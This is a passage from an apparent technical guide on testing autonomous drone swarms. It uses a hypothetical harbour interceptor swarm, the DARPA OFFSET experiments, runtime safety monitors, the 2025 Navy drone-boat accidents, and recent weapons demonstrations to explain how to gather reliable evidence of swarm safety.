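Feedback can turn a small problem into a large one if each member's reaction makes it worse. Engineers from Northrop Grumman ran into this in OFFSET, a DARPA programme that sent large swarms through mock towns. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), their account of the system, explains that the standard messaging software failed beyond a few tens of vehicles. When many radios transmitted at once, messages got lost and the software sent them again. The added traffic eventually made the network practically unusable, even though no radio had malfunctioned. The engineers wrote replacement software that sends one message to many vehicles at once and does not repeat unimportant ones.

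Delayed messages can stop a group from agreeing who does what. Suppose two identical interceptors claim the same attack drone at the same moment, and each withdraws if it receives a rival claim. If messages take half a second to arrive, each interceptor then receives the other's claim and withdraws. Half a second later, each learns that the other has withdrawn and claims the drone again. The attack drone gets 50 metres closer in each cycle. Engineers call it livelock when every member is active but the group makes no progress. A tester would never see it with one interceptor, or with two whose claims were a second apart. Making each interceptor wait a random time before it claims again usually breaks the cycle.

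A larger group of robots can perform worse than a smaller one when they compete for the same task or space. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) cites a 2002 study of robots that collect objects. As the group grew, its total output rose at first, while the output of each robot fell. Beyond a certain size, the robots got in each other's way so much that the total fell too.

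### Shared errors and voting

Groups can reduce errors by voting, but only if the members make different mistakes. Suppose three interceptors vote on whether a craft is an attack drone, and each is wrong 5% of the time. The majority is wrong when two or all three are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as glare on identical cameras, makes all three wrong 1% of the time. Each drone is still wrong 5% of the time overall, and its other errors are independent. The majority is then wrong about twice as often:

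| Errors | Majority wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| Shared cause 1% of the time | 1.5% | 1% |
| Completely shared | 5% | 5% |

Adding more interceptors to the vote would not solve this. With eleven, independent errors almost never produce a wrong majority, but the glare still makes the majority wrong 1% of the time.

Testers can detect a shared cause of errors by recording every vote and counting the encounters in which all three drones are wrong. If errors were independent, this would happen about once in 8,000 encounters. The shared cause in the table would produce about ten cases in 1,000. Two cases in 1,000 would be strong evidence against independence, since independent errors would produce two or more less than 1% of the time. The test works only if the encounters include the conditions that cause shared errors, so testers should vary the glare,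 the haze and the angle from which all three drones see the craft.

### Requirements for the group and its members

A requirement for the group describes a result that no single drone can guarantee. Each one needs a matching rule that tells the members what to do. For the harbour, four of them might be:

| Matter | Requirement for the group | Rule for each interceptor |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | With no intruders present, an interceptor is within 2 kilometres of every point on the edge of the circle | Move towards the midpoint between the two neighbours |
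| Separation | No two interceptors come within 20 metres of each other | Turn away when another is reported within 50 metres |
| Time to agree | Within 3 seconds of a claim, all interceptors in radio contact list the same pursuers for that target | Repeat each claim until the others confirm it |
| Stop order | When the operator stops the whole swarm, all twelve break off within 2 seconds, 99% of the time | Break off within 2 seconds |

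Testers should check whether the rules each member follows are strong enough to produce the result required of the group. The separation rule is too weak. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, measured a delay of about half a second while small drones exchanged and checked their predicted movements. With that delay, two harbour interceptors approaching each other at a combined 60 metres per second would receive a report that they are 50 metres apart when they are only 20 metres apart, and would break the group's separation limit before either could turn. A rule that took effect at 100 metres would leave them about 0.8 seconds to turn before they reached the limit.

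If each of the twelve interceptors obeys 99% of stop orders in time and their failures are independent, all twelve will obey in time on only 89% of orders (0.99 multiplied by itself twelve times). For the group to reach 99%, each interceptor must reach 99.92%. Testing the group directly is simpler. If the whole swarm obeys 299 orders without a failure, testers can claim the 99% with the usual confidence, without assuming that the failures are independent.

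A swarm with spare members can achieve coverage more easily. Eight interceptors spaced evenly around the edge of the circle are enough, so the swarm could lose four and still comply, as long as the others spread out again.

Requirements should also state which phases of flight they apply to. *Flocking behavior for dynamic and complex swarm structures* (2026) scores drones on cohesion (staying together), separation and alignment (flying in the same direction). Its published results cover only steady flight, leaving out take-off, landing and initial positioning. This is reasonable for a study of flocking, but in Brown and Adams's simulations most of the crowding occurred near the launch area. A harbour test that left out the same phases could miss the worst of the crowding.

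### Checking every combination by counting

Model checking quickly becomes difficult for a swarm, because twelve interceptors, each with four operating states, have 16.8 million possible combinations of states. If it does not matter which interceptor is in which state, engineers can record only how many are in each. This leaves 455 combinations, such as "nine on patrol, two pursuing, one returning". To distinguish between the two makers' drones, engineers can count each group of six separately, which gives 7,056 combinations.

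Probabilistic model checking adds a probability or rate to each change of state. A program can then calculate how likely the group is to reach a forbidden combination of states within a given time. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) used this method on five robots that fetch items in a cloakroom. Two of the group requirements were that no robot may enter the area in front of a fire exit and that no more than one may be in the buffer zone around it.

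The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator and 10 in a detailed one. They used the results to set the probabilities in a model with six states, such as searching, picking up and avoiding a collision. They then checked about 55 properties of the model with a program called PRISM. PRISM showed that the group could break the fire-exit rule and printed a sequence of steps in which a robot entered the area at step 11 of 200.

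The model also showed that the simulated robots spent more time avoiding collisions than doing their job. The researchers saw a risk of livelock and planned to add random time limits on avoidance.

Finally, the researchers ran five trials with real robots and tracked them with external cameras. The real robots also broke the rule, and spent longer in the wrong places than the simulated ones:

| Average time in a 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
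|---|---|---|
| A robot in front of the exit | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the buffer zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| One robot in the buffer zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

The robots moved at random and avoided obstacles, but apparently had no rule that kept them away from the exit. The requirement applied only to the group as a whole. As one remedy, the researchers suggest marking the exit with a radio beacon and programming each robot to avoid it.

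All three kinds of evidence show that the swarm fails, which is enough to justify a redesign. If all three had shown a pass, the evidence would be much weaker, because the model took its probabilities from the simulators and could not reveal behaviour that they left out. The researchers also averaged the simulation data across trials before building the model, which can hide a rare sequence of events. And the model counts robots without recording their positions or identities, so a harbour model of this kind could show that two interceptors are pursuing targets but not whether they are pursuing the same one.

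### Running the whole group many times

When positions and timing matter, testers can simulate the whole swarm many times with random variations and measure the group's result in each run. Brown and Adams did this before OFFSET's final exercise, to find out how to launch 60 drones from a small area. They tested four distances between parked drones (from 2 to 5 metres), five numbers of launch waves (from one to six) and two layouts of the launch area. They ran each combination 20 times, for a total of 800 runs for that site, and did another 800 for a different mock town.

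The best spacing depended on what was measured. Drones parked 2 metres apart had the fewest blockages, meaning occasions when a drone could not find a clear path, but they spent far more time blocked than drones parked 4 or 5 metres apart. Some were stuck for so long that they had little chance to meet a new blockage. Anyone who counted only blockages would have chosen the worst spacing. The same problem exists in the harbour. If two interceptors are stuck for a minute because both are trying to claim one target, a log might record a single conflict, so testers should also measure how long each attack drone goes unopposed.

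Simulations of large swarms often leave out the vehicles' real software. Northrop Grumman's detailed simulator ran the same code as the vehicles but could handle only about ten on one computer. Its simple simulator handled more than 100 by imitating their behaviour, without running their navigation or sensing programs. A simulator like this can reveal a poor plan for dividing up work, but not a fault caused by the real programs. Harbour testers should simulate all twelve interceptors with their actual software, even if that takes several computers.

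### Removing members and links

Drones crash, run out of power and lose contact, so testers should cause these failures deliberately while the swarm is working. A silent failure, in which a drone stops without sending a message, is especially dangerous. If a harbour interceptor claims an attack drone and then crashes silently, the others may ignore that target because its claim is still on record. Another interceptor is supposed to take over within 5 seconds, so claims need to expire when the drone that made them stops renewing them.

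*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) describes a useful simulator test in which 34 drones have to fill 34 places in a formation. The tests remove 10% to 75% of the drones at random, remove every drone in a region, set off cascades of failures, and keep adding and removing drones. One version adds ten spare drones to see whether they replace lost ones. The harshest setting combines a short radio range, 50% message loss, three times the usual motor noise and an incomplete map. In this setting, the swarm can split into groups that have no contact with each other.

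The simulator can also repeat any run exactly. When the researchers repeated 1,920 earlier runs, every result matched the original. Testers can therefore replay a failure after a software change to see whether the change fixed it.

Removing swarm members at random can miss the ones that matter most. Suppose two harbour interceptors relay messages around a tall building, and the swarm splits only if both fail. A test that removes three of the twelve interceptors at random has a 4.5% chance of removing both relays. After ten such tests, there is a 63% chance that none of them has removed both. In simulation, testers can try all 4,096 possible sets of surviving interceptors. In flight tests, they should remove both relays on purpose.

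Cutting links can also make the score wrong. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) includes a simulated surveillance mission in which users can introduce faults and compare how two monitors respond. When reports of a violation get lost, a basic central monitor can show an all-clear, while the other shows "unknown". Harbour testers should likewise record each requirement as met, broken or unknown, and not count an unknown as a pass.

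### AERoS

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, set out a process for collecting this evidence and turning it into an argument that a swarm is safe. They adapted it from guidance on machine learning. It has six stages, and engineers go back to earlier ones when they find a problem:

1. Describe the swarm, its surroundings and the hazards it could cause as a group.
2. Write safety requirements for the group.
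3. Decide which places and faults the tests must include, and what information each member can have.
4. Design the members' rules and test whether they produce the intended group behaviour.
5. Verify each requirement with a suitable method.
6. Put the software in real vehicles, test again in realistic settings, and log where reality may differ from the earlier tests.

The most useful idea for a tester is the second stage's use of separate limits for normal operation, operation with faults, and the worst acceptable case. For the cloakroom, the swarm must have fewer than one high-impact collision a day without faults and fewer than two with faults. Other limits apply when 10% of the robots lose all communication or when 50% have faults in half their wheels. A harbour version could require full coverage when one interceptor is missing, and at least one interceptor on every attack drone when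 four interceptors are missing.

Some of the example limits would be hard to test. Under one, collisions may increase by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose communication. If the normal rate were one collision a day, testers would have to distinguish it from 1.001 a day, which would take millions of days. Percentage limits also give odd results in small groups. A rule that fewer than 10% of robots may be stationary outside the delivery area allows four out of 50, one out of 12 and none out of five.

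AERoS covers faults that arise from interactions between swarm members, but it does not cover swarms whose members learn. It also lacks a complete worked example. The harbour testers could use it to organise their work on coordination, but would need separate evidence for the recognition software.

### From 5 vehicles to 50

A group of n vehicles contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 vehicles form 10 pairs and 50 form 1,225. If each pair has a conflict, such as a near miss, once every 100 hours, the 5 vehicles have one conflict every ten hours and the 50 have one about every five minutes, which is more than 120 times as often.

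This assumes that the conflict rate per pair stays the same, as it roughly would if all 50 drones flew at random in the space that 5 had used. If the space also grew tenfold, any two drones would meet about a tenth as often, and total conflicts would rise only about twelvefold. The harbour's area is fixed, so near misses should grow roughly in line with the number of pairs. Doubling the swarm from 12 to 24 drones would raise the number of pairs from 66 to 276, so a reasonable first estimate is four times as many near misses.

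Results from a small swarm carry over best when each drone responds only to a few neighbours, the spacing stays the same, and the drones share nothing that can become overloaded. A radio channel breaks the last condition. Suppose each interceptor sends five messages a second and each message occupies the channel for 8 milliseconds, so that every drone uses 4% of the channel. If messages arrive at random, a standard formula for queues gives these average delays:

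| Drones | Channel in use | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 10 milliseconds |
| 8 | 32% | 12 milliseconds |
| 12 | 48% | 15 milliseconds |
| 20 | 80% | 40 milliseconds |
| 24 | 96% | 200 milliseconds |
| 25 or more | Full | Grows without limit |

A tester who drew a straight line through the first three results would predict a delay of 24 milliseconds for 24 drones, about an eighth of the true figure. Repeated messages would make the real delay even longer. The Northrop Grumman engineers found a threshold like this only by building larger groups.

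Testers should increase the number of drones in steps, to somewhat more than the planned size, and record how much of each shared resource is in use, including the operator's attention and the launch area. Adding virtual drones to real ones can load the network and the operator, but it may not reproduce crowding in the air. In the OFFSET system that Brown and Adams studied, virtual drones did not block real ones and were not blocked themselves.

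Results from one place may not hold in another, even for a swarm of the same size. *Temperament Engineering* (2026) points out that the layout of an area affects which robots meet and cooperate, and recommends rehearsing whole missions in simulation before deployment. Brown and Adams saw results change with location when they assigned the same number of drones to two different sets of buildings in one mock town. Launching in two waves worked best for one set, but the other benefited from more waves.

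### The OFFSET experiments, 2018 to 2021

OFFSET aimed to let small infantry units use up to 250 air and ground vehicles in towns. Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each built a swarm system, and DARPA held six field experiments of increasing size. The first took place at a fire department training site in New York in March 2018, and the last at Fort Campbell, an army base on the Kentucky–Tennessee border, in November 2021. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports that the two teams together used more than 300 vehicles there.

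The final scenario was a raid on a mock town where an enemy was developing a biological weapon. The swarms had to survey the town, find and isolate targets, enter buildings and hold ground. Printed tags stood for people, bombs and information. Some tags had radio devices that could "disable" a robot if it came too close.

| | Northrop Grumman | Raytheon BBN |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at the final experiment | 274 | 183 |
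| Vehicles in a run | Up to 174 at once | 74 in the run on 16 November, some of them several times |
| What the team measured | Objects found, area covered, operating time | Number, place and length of blockages, commands issued, commander's workload |
| Main faults | Position and sensor errors, tasks that passed from one vehicle to another | Crowding at launch, disruption by strong winds |

Northrop Grumman's team showed that one operator could command 174 vehicles, and kept operations going for a full 3.5-hour run. In a run with 100 vehicles, the swarm found about 600 tagged objects in the first 20 minutes. But the operator worked with a commander, an engineer who monitored the vehicles' condition, a field officer and eight or nine support staff. The ground vehicles could not steer precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team mostly took part in the survey phase. When one vehicle failed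 at a task, another had to take over the task, and the failures could cascade. The central software that assigned tasks was also a single point of failure, because no one could command the swarm without it.

Brown and Adams compared Raytheon BBN's run on 16 November with 20 simulations of the same plan. The real drones had 31 blockages at the start, and the simulated ones had 38 on average. In the real run, 195 blockages lasted less than 30 seconds, compared with an average of 203 in simulation. The timing of the blockages also matched well, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect match). This is good evidence that the simulator could help plan a launch, but weaker evidence about a battle, because the simulator had no enemy. The simulations had many blockages around one fortified building, where the real run had none because enemy devices had disabled the drones.

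The commander also intervened to clear the congestion, by moving drones to a new height or cancelling their tasks. The test therefore measured the swarm and its commander together. According to Oregon State University, commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. The estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, although the commander still completed the missions. For a harbour operator who has 10 seconds to stop a wrong attack, frequent overload would be a serious finding even if every mission succeeded.

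### What later tests add

More recent public tests are mostly smaller than OFFSET's, but some measure the causes of group behaviour more closely. In a study by Phillips and colleagues, each drone calculates a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, then broadcasts it. If a drone's box overlaps one it receives from another drone, it takes avoiding action. The researchers flew eight drones together outdoors six times, as part of a campaign of 140 individual flights, and avoided all collisions.

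The check took 500 to 520 milliseconds on average, and broadcasting took roughly 300 to 500 of those, so a faster network would help much more than a faster processor. Calculation time still mattered. When the researchers allowed one millisecond for it, the boxes were so large that two drones on safe paths appeared to be in danger. With 50 milliseconds, the false alarm disappeared.

*Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) studies another kind of threshold, a phase transition, where a flock's movement changes abruptly as conditions change gradually. The researchers flew drones outdoors near Bordeaux in a virtual arena 50 metres across. In one scenario, an extra drone repeatedly flew towards the centre of the swarm. They then repeated the scenarios in simulation, using a flight model based on the real flights. Harbour testers could use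 the same method to see whether the interceptors stay apart when an intruder flies through the middle of the group.

Combat use provides much larger numbers but less detail. Fink and Westlake, who develop swarm software, write in *NATO Drones* (2026) that one such product has supported more than 100,000 missions in Ukraine. Without a count of failures, this figure is weak evidence of reliability.

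If six swarm flights end without a collision, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 39% of such flights would end in one. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 recent papers on swarms and found that 8% included an outdoor experiment and 1% included one with more than three drones. With so little published flight data, the harbour testers would have to measure most of their failure rates themselves, by flying all twelve interceptors together.

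## Trials with real vehicles

The harbour testers should add one difficulty at a time rather than fly all twelve interceptors together from the start. When a new kind of failure appears, the cause is then probably whatever they added last. If they add everything at once, they may spend weeks working out whether a near miss came from the wind, the jamming or the other maker's software.

### Seven stages

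For the harbour, the stages could be:

| Stage | What the testers add | What must be true before they move on |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate vehicles | Cheap unarmed drones that carry the interceptors' software | The drones obey stop orders and lost-link rules, and their decisions match the simulation within an agreed limit |
| One vehicle | A real interceptor without a warhead | It turns and reacts as the simulator predicted, and testers can always stop it |
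| A few vehicles | Two, then four, then six interceptors from one maker | No two come within 20 metres of each other, and all agree on the pursuers within 3 seconds of a claim |
| Mixed makers | The other maker's interceptors | Every intruder gets a pursuer, whichever maker's interceptor is nearer or claims first, and each maker's drones avoid a stalled one from the other |
| Degraded communications | Delays, lost messages and jamming | Every interceptor that loses the operator for 5 seconds breaks off and returns |
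| Free-playing adversary | A hostile team that chooses its own tactics | The makers have fixed each weakness the team found, or commanders have accepted it as a limit on use |
| Ordinary operators | Port staff in place of engineers at the control station | The swarm and its operator meet the requirements together |

Testers need enough runs under each condition to support conclusions about it. A change to the software, such as a new way for drones to claim targets, can mean repeating several stages of testing.

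A surrogate is a stand-in vehicle that carries the software under test. DARPA used surrogates in RACER, a programme on driverless off-road vehicles. Joint Forces News reports that DARPA gave every team vehicles with the same performance, sensors and computers, so that it could compare the teams' software with each other and with human drivers. In the first experiment, the vehicles made more than 40 runs of two miles each on six desert courses, according to Army Technology. SpaceWar's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) describes the third experiment, a year later, when the vehicles first ran with nobody aboard. A safety operator still followed in a chase vehicle. DARPA held eight experiments in all.

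A surrogate that flies slower than the real interceptor can make the software look better than it is. If the software takes 0.6 seconds to decide, a surrogate flying at 15 metres per second travels 9 metres in that time, while an interceptor flying at 60 metres per second travels 36 metres. Testers therefore repeat the basic checks with one real interceptor before they fly several.

Trials with ordinary operators come last in the table because their results depend on all the earlier stages. If the makers redesign the operator's screen after a trial, the trial no longer shows how well people can use the current one. Norway took about four years to reach this stage with a swarm called Valkyrie. *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, from the Norwegian military's research institute (FFI), reports that the swarm first flew in 2020 and that operational personnel tried it in a winter exercise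 in 2024.

Operators can still advise the makers from the start, as long as nobody treats their advice as a test score. Oliverio (2026), in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, describes an experiment at Fort Bragg in August, where soldiers planned routes and flew small drones during an obstacle-breaching exercise. The soldiers and the companies collected feedback, but the account gives no scores. The Patriot tests had the same weakness, as they often measured soldiers' performance by questionnaire.

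None of the seven stages needs a live warhead, and testers can check the warhead separately. Germany did this in November 2026 with two loitering munitions, Stark's Virtus and Helsing's HX-2. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reports that the trials covered the last part of an attack, from the approach to the warhead's effect. The harbour testers would still need a few complete firings at the end, because a warhead's weight may change how an interceptor flies.

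### What to record

A ground camera can show that an interceptor flew towards a police drone and turned away at the last moment, but not why it turned. The software may have corrected its classification of the drone, which would be a success. Alternatively, the operator may have ordered a stop, or the interceptor may have lost its link or run low on battery. In those cases, the software might still have been treating the police drone as a target.

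The Pentagon's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* recommends recording what the system perceived, how it interpreted this and how it reached its decision. It calls the method cognitive instrumentation. These records help testers to tell a coding error from a poor algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor. For each harbour flight, testers should record:

- the true position of every craft, measured by equipment outside the swarm
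- the sensor data that each interceptor received
- each label, its confidence score and the next most likely label
- each interceptor's target, its operating state and the reason for each change
- every message, with the times at which it left and arrived
- what the operator saw and did
- every intervention by the test team
- the weather, the settings and the software versions

The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme shows how much internal records can matter. Its engineers modified small glide bombs to exchange data and divide targets among themselves under rules loaded before the flight. In the first trial, in December 2020, an F-16 released two of the bombs, and neither hit the target it had chosen. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the bombs had communicated and identified the two highest-priority targets. But someone had loaded the wrong software, so the new target positions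 never reached the navigation systems, and the bombs flew to a preset fail-safe location. Without the internal records, an investigator who knew only where the bombs landed might have blamed the software that chose the targets. The Air Force released four bombs in a second trial in February 2021, and six from two aircraft in May.

Recording everything takes a lot of storage. If each harbour interceptor takes 25 images a second at 1 megabyte each, the swarm produces about 1 terabyte an hour. Testers could store labels and states continuously but keep full images only around selections, stop orders and near misses. They should also keep a random sample of the rest, because an attack drone the software failed to detect would not trigger recording. Logging can also slow the computer that makes the decisions, so testers should compare decision times with logging on and off.

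Even complete records may not explain a neural network's choice. They can show that its score for "attack drone" jumped from 0.2 to 0.9 between two images, but not what in the second image caused the jump. The guidebook acknowledges this limit and a lack of tools for cognitive instrumentation.

Testers can learn more by changing something and watching the result. The guidebook describes a separate control panel that lets testers alter sensor readings, insert software faults and stop the vehicle in an emergency. At the harbour, they could use it to make one interceptor mislabel a police drone and see whether the operator notices. They would have to remove or lock this access before deployment, since an intruder could use it too.

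### The runtime monitor

A runtime monitor is separate onboard software that checks the autonomy software's actions and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. The guidebook calls this method runtime assurance and describes it as a deterministic wrapper around the autonomy software, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same response. If a monitor has only a few fixed rules, engineers may be able to check it completely, even when the autonomy software contains a neural network that they cannot check completely.

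In the harbour trials, each interceptor's monitor could check five conditions ten times a second: whether the interceptor was inside the test range, whether it was far enough from other craft, whether a stop order was active for its target, whether the operator had had 10 seconds to object to an attack, and whether the link had been down for 5 seconds. If a check showed danger, the monitor would take control and send the interceptor to a holding area or back to base.

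The monitor has to act early enough for the interceptor to avoid the danger. Suppose an interceptor flies at 60 metres per second straight towards the edge of the range. It travels 30 metres in the half second that the monitor needs to detect the danger and take over. Its tightest turn carries it another 120 metres towards the edge, and its measured position may be wrong by 10 metres. The monitor must therefore act at least 160 metres before the edge.

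If the monitor kept that margin on every side of a square range 2 kilometres across, the interceptors would lose about 30% of the area. A monitor that allowed for speed and direction would waste less space but be harder to verify. According to the guidebook, defining such boundaries and checking them in real time is a significant challenge.

Testers can check the monitor by replacing the autonomy with a program that deliberately heads for the boundary, ignores stop orders or flies at other drones. They should start with bench tests that run the real computer at full load, then fly against an imaginary boundary well inside the real one. Late takeovers are dangerous, but needless ones matter too. A monitor that wrongly takes over once in 100,000 checks will interrupt a single drone about every three hours and a swarm of twelve about every 14 minutes.

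A monitor can create a new danger when it takes control of a drone. If two interceptors are flying head-on and one monitor turns its drone left while the other turns its drone right, both drones move to the same side and may still collide. If jamming cuts every link at once, twelve monitors may send twelve interceptors back to the same landing area. Testers therefore need to trigger takeovers in the whole group as well as in single drones.

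Testers should count each takeover by the monitor as a failure of the autonomy. Otherwise, 20 flights with nine takeovers and no collisions would look like 20 clean flights. This is especially important if the makers plan to remove the monitor before deployment, because each of those nine failures could then cause an accident.

A monitor with these five checks cannot catch a confident misidentification within the permitted limits. Suppose the software labels a police drone an attack drone with 97% confidence. The police drone is inside the circle, the link works, and the operator has 10 seconds to object but does not. Every check passes, so the interceptor attacks. A check on confidence would not help, because the confidence is high. A second recognition program in the monitor might help, but it could make the same mistake and would make the monitor much harder to verify.

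### How much other evidence a monitor can replace

Validating the monitor may not reduce the evidence testers need about the autonomy. According to the guidebook, a monitor's data should help with certification and its protection should allow more daring trials, but the monitor also requires additional verification and validation.

Testing the autonomy and the monitor separately could take far fewer flights when the monitor can detect the danger. Suppose the port wants an interceptor to leave the permitted area on at most one flight in 10,000. Showing this directly takes nearly 30,000 flights without a failure. Testers could instead set separate limits, as with the software and the operator, and show that the autonomy heads out of the area on fewer than one flight in 100 and that the monitor misses fewer than one in 100 such attempts. Each part takes 299 trials without a failure, and testers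 can run many of the monitor trials on a bench.

Here too, the autonomy and the monitor must fail independently. If they use the same satellite receiver, a wrong position will mislead both. If wrong positions cause half of the autonomy's attempts to leave the area, the monitor will miss that half, and the interceptor will leave about once in 200 flights. A monitor that replaces other evidence should therefore have its own source of position data. The five-check monitor does not reduce the testing needed for target recognition.

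### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat made by BlackSea Technologies out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a US Navy test. The uncrewed boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. DefenseScoop, which first reported the accident, says the Navy stopped the test early and asked the Coast Guard and harbour patrol for help. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

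In July, boats from BlackSea and its rival Saronic took part in another Navy test off California. Reuters, which obtained videos, reports that one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit the stalled boat's side, leapt over its deck and crashed back into the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the stalled boat, from its appearance, as a Saronic Corsair and the moving one as a BlackSea GARC.

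A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. In the towing accident, someone had sent "an inadvertent command" that started the engine, according to The Maritime Executive.

This explanation is too general to show which fault to fix, and the Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. The pause does not establish whose software failed, and L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

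BlackSea had delivered more than 100 GARCs by August 2025, so the Navy was still discovering basic problems after production had begun. Trials are meant to find faults, and a collision between two empty boats can reveal one without endangering a crew, but the towing accident did endanger a person.

The harbour testers can draw several precautions from these accidents. Before mixed flights at full speed, they should stop one maker's drone in the path of the other's and check that the moving drone avoids it, starting slowly and with a dummy in place of the stopped drone. They also need one command that stops every vehicle on the range, and they should use it before anyone starts diagnosing a stalled vehicle. A boat moving at 20 metres per second covers 500 metres in 25 seconds, so engineers absorbed in a software fault may not notice it in time.

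Before people handle an interceptor, the crew should physically disconnect its motors. A runtime monitor might not have prevented the towing accident, because starting the engine is normally a permitted command. The monitor would have had to detect that the boat was under tow.

### Tests and demonstrations

Two months before the towing accident, the Navy office that buys drone boats announced a successful demonstration of the software controlling BlackSea's vessels, calling it "a major step forward", according to Reuters. The announcement may have been accurate, but it could not show that the boats were reliable.

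A demonstration shows that a system can do something at least once. One success in one attempt rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 95%. A test measures whether the system does it well enough, and failure must be a possible result. The signs of a test are a stated hypothesis, a pass mark fixed beforehand, independent scoring, and published failures.

Three events reported in autumn 2026 show the difference. On 12 November, the US Army launched drones from an uncrewed ground vehicle at Grafenwoehr in Germany, and the drones struck a target autonomously. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (2026) uses the word "test" in its headline but describes the event as a demonstration. The Army wanted to learn whether such systems could strike at greater distances, keep soldiers out of danger and cost less.

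Another drone had first dropped smoke on the target at Grafenwoehr. It is unclear from the account whether the smoke marked the target or hid it, which could greatly change how hard the task was. The account also gives no number of attempts or pass mark. The Army's own weapons development centre ran the event, and soldiers flew a separate strike by hand.

DARPA held its event on 15 October at Fort Knox, Kentucky, with four vehicles from the RACER programme. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reports that one vehicle used satellite images to climb a hill while the others waited. It stopped when it spotted a possible target, and two others moved up to support it. A simulated rocket strike then hit a target about 300 yards away.

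In the trial described in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, a human operator had to approve any engagement. The trial could therefore show how the vehicles searched and moved together, but not whether they could be trusted to choose a target. DARPA's deputy programme manager said the aim was to find out how useful such vehicles could be and what the technical challenges were. This aim is reasonable for an early experiment, but almost any outcome would meet it.

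The drone in the Swedish trial comes closest to an autonomous weapon. The trial took place in January, but the press reported it in September. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) reports that a BAE Systems drone with software from the company Scaleout found several objects on a snowy range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. A pilot stood by but did not intervene.

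Amir (2026) points out in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that people had defined the mission and its limits, and that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. If the map left only valid targets within reach, the drone could not have attacked a civilian vehicle, so the strike is little evidence of whether it would have spared one. The link to the pilot also worked throughout, so the flight could not show how the drone behaves without that link.

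Scaleout joined NATO's DIANA programme for new companies in 2025, according to 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026), but Amir's phrase "NATO-backed" does not mean that NATO judged the flight. Scaleout's own account, *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), describes its system as validated in an Arctic strike demonstration. It names a different drone, so it may be about another flight. It reports that the system located targets to within 1–2 metres but does not give the number of flights, missed targets or false detections.

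The German trials of November make a useful comparison:

| Event | Stated question | Pass mark | Who kept score | Published failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Army, Grafenwoehr | Broad: can these systems extend range, cut risk and save money? | None reported | No independent scorer reported | None |
| DARPA, Fort Knox | Exploratory: what are the value and the challenges? | None reported | No independent scorer reported | None |
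| Swedish drone | No measurable hypothesis reported | None reported | No independent scorer reported | None |
| German munitions | Do they reliably hit designated targets, and do the warheads work? | Implied but not published | The armed forces' test centre ran key parts | None |

The three autumn stories describe demonstrations. The German trials look more like a test, because the munitions could have failed and a state test centre did much of the work. But Höller reports that the procurement office disclosed neither the number of shots nor the success rates. A perfect record could mean three hits from three shots, which leaves failure rates of up to 63% plausible, or 60 from 60, which rules out rates above 5%. The lawyers and officials who approve the weapon need to see these figures, though the armed forces may have good reason to keep them from an enemy.

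The Swedish developers could turn their demonstration into a test without changing the drone. They would first state how often it must choose correctly. An outside team would then place military and civilian vehicles where the developers did not expect them. Some runs should contain no valid target, so the correct decision is to attack nothing. The drone could fly unarmed, with a camera recording its choice. The outside team would score every run, including those the developers wanted to discard, and report wrong selections separately from missed targets.

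## Judging the evidence and testing again after changes

By the end of the trials, the harbour testers have thousands of recorded encounters, 10,000 simulated stop orders, a proof about the interceptors' operating states, several weeks of mixed flights and a report from the hostile team. Nobody can average these results, because a proof has no failure rate and the hostile team did not choose its attacks at random. Someone still has to decide whether the evidence as a whole justifies putting the swarm on duty.

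### An assurance case for the harbour

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The Pentagon's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* describes how to build one. The team building the case starts with a claim about the whole system, breaks it into sub-claims specific enough to check, and explains why the evidence supports each one. The team also lists and answers "defeaters", which are doubts that would undermine a claim.

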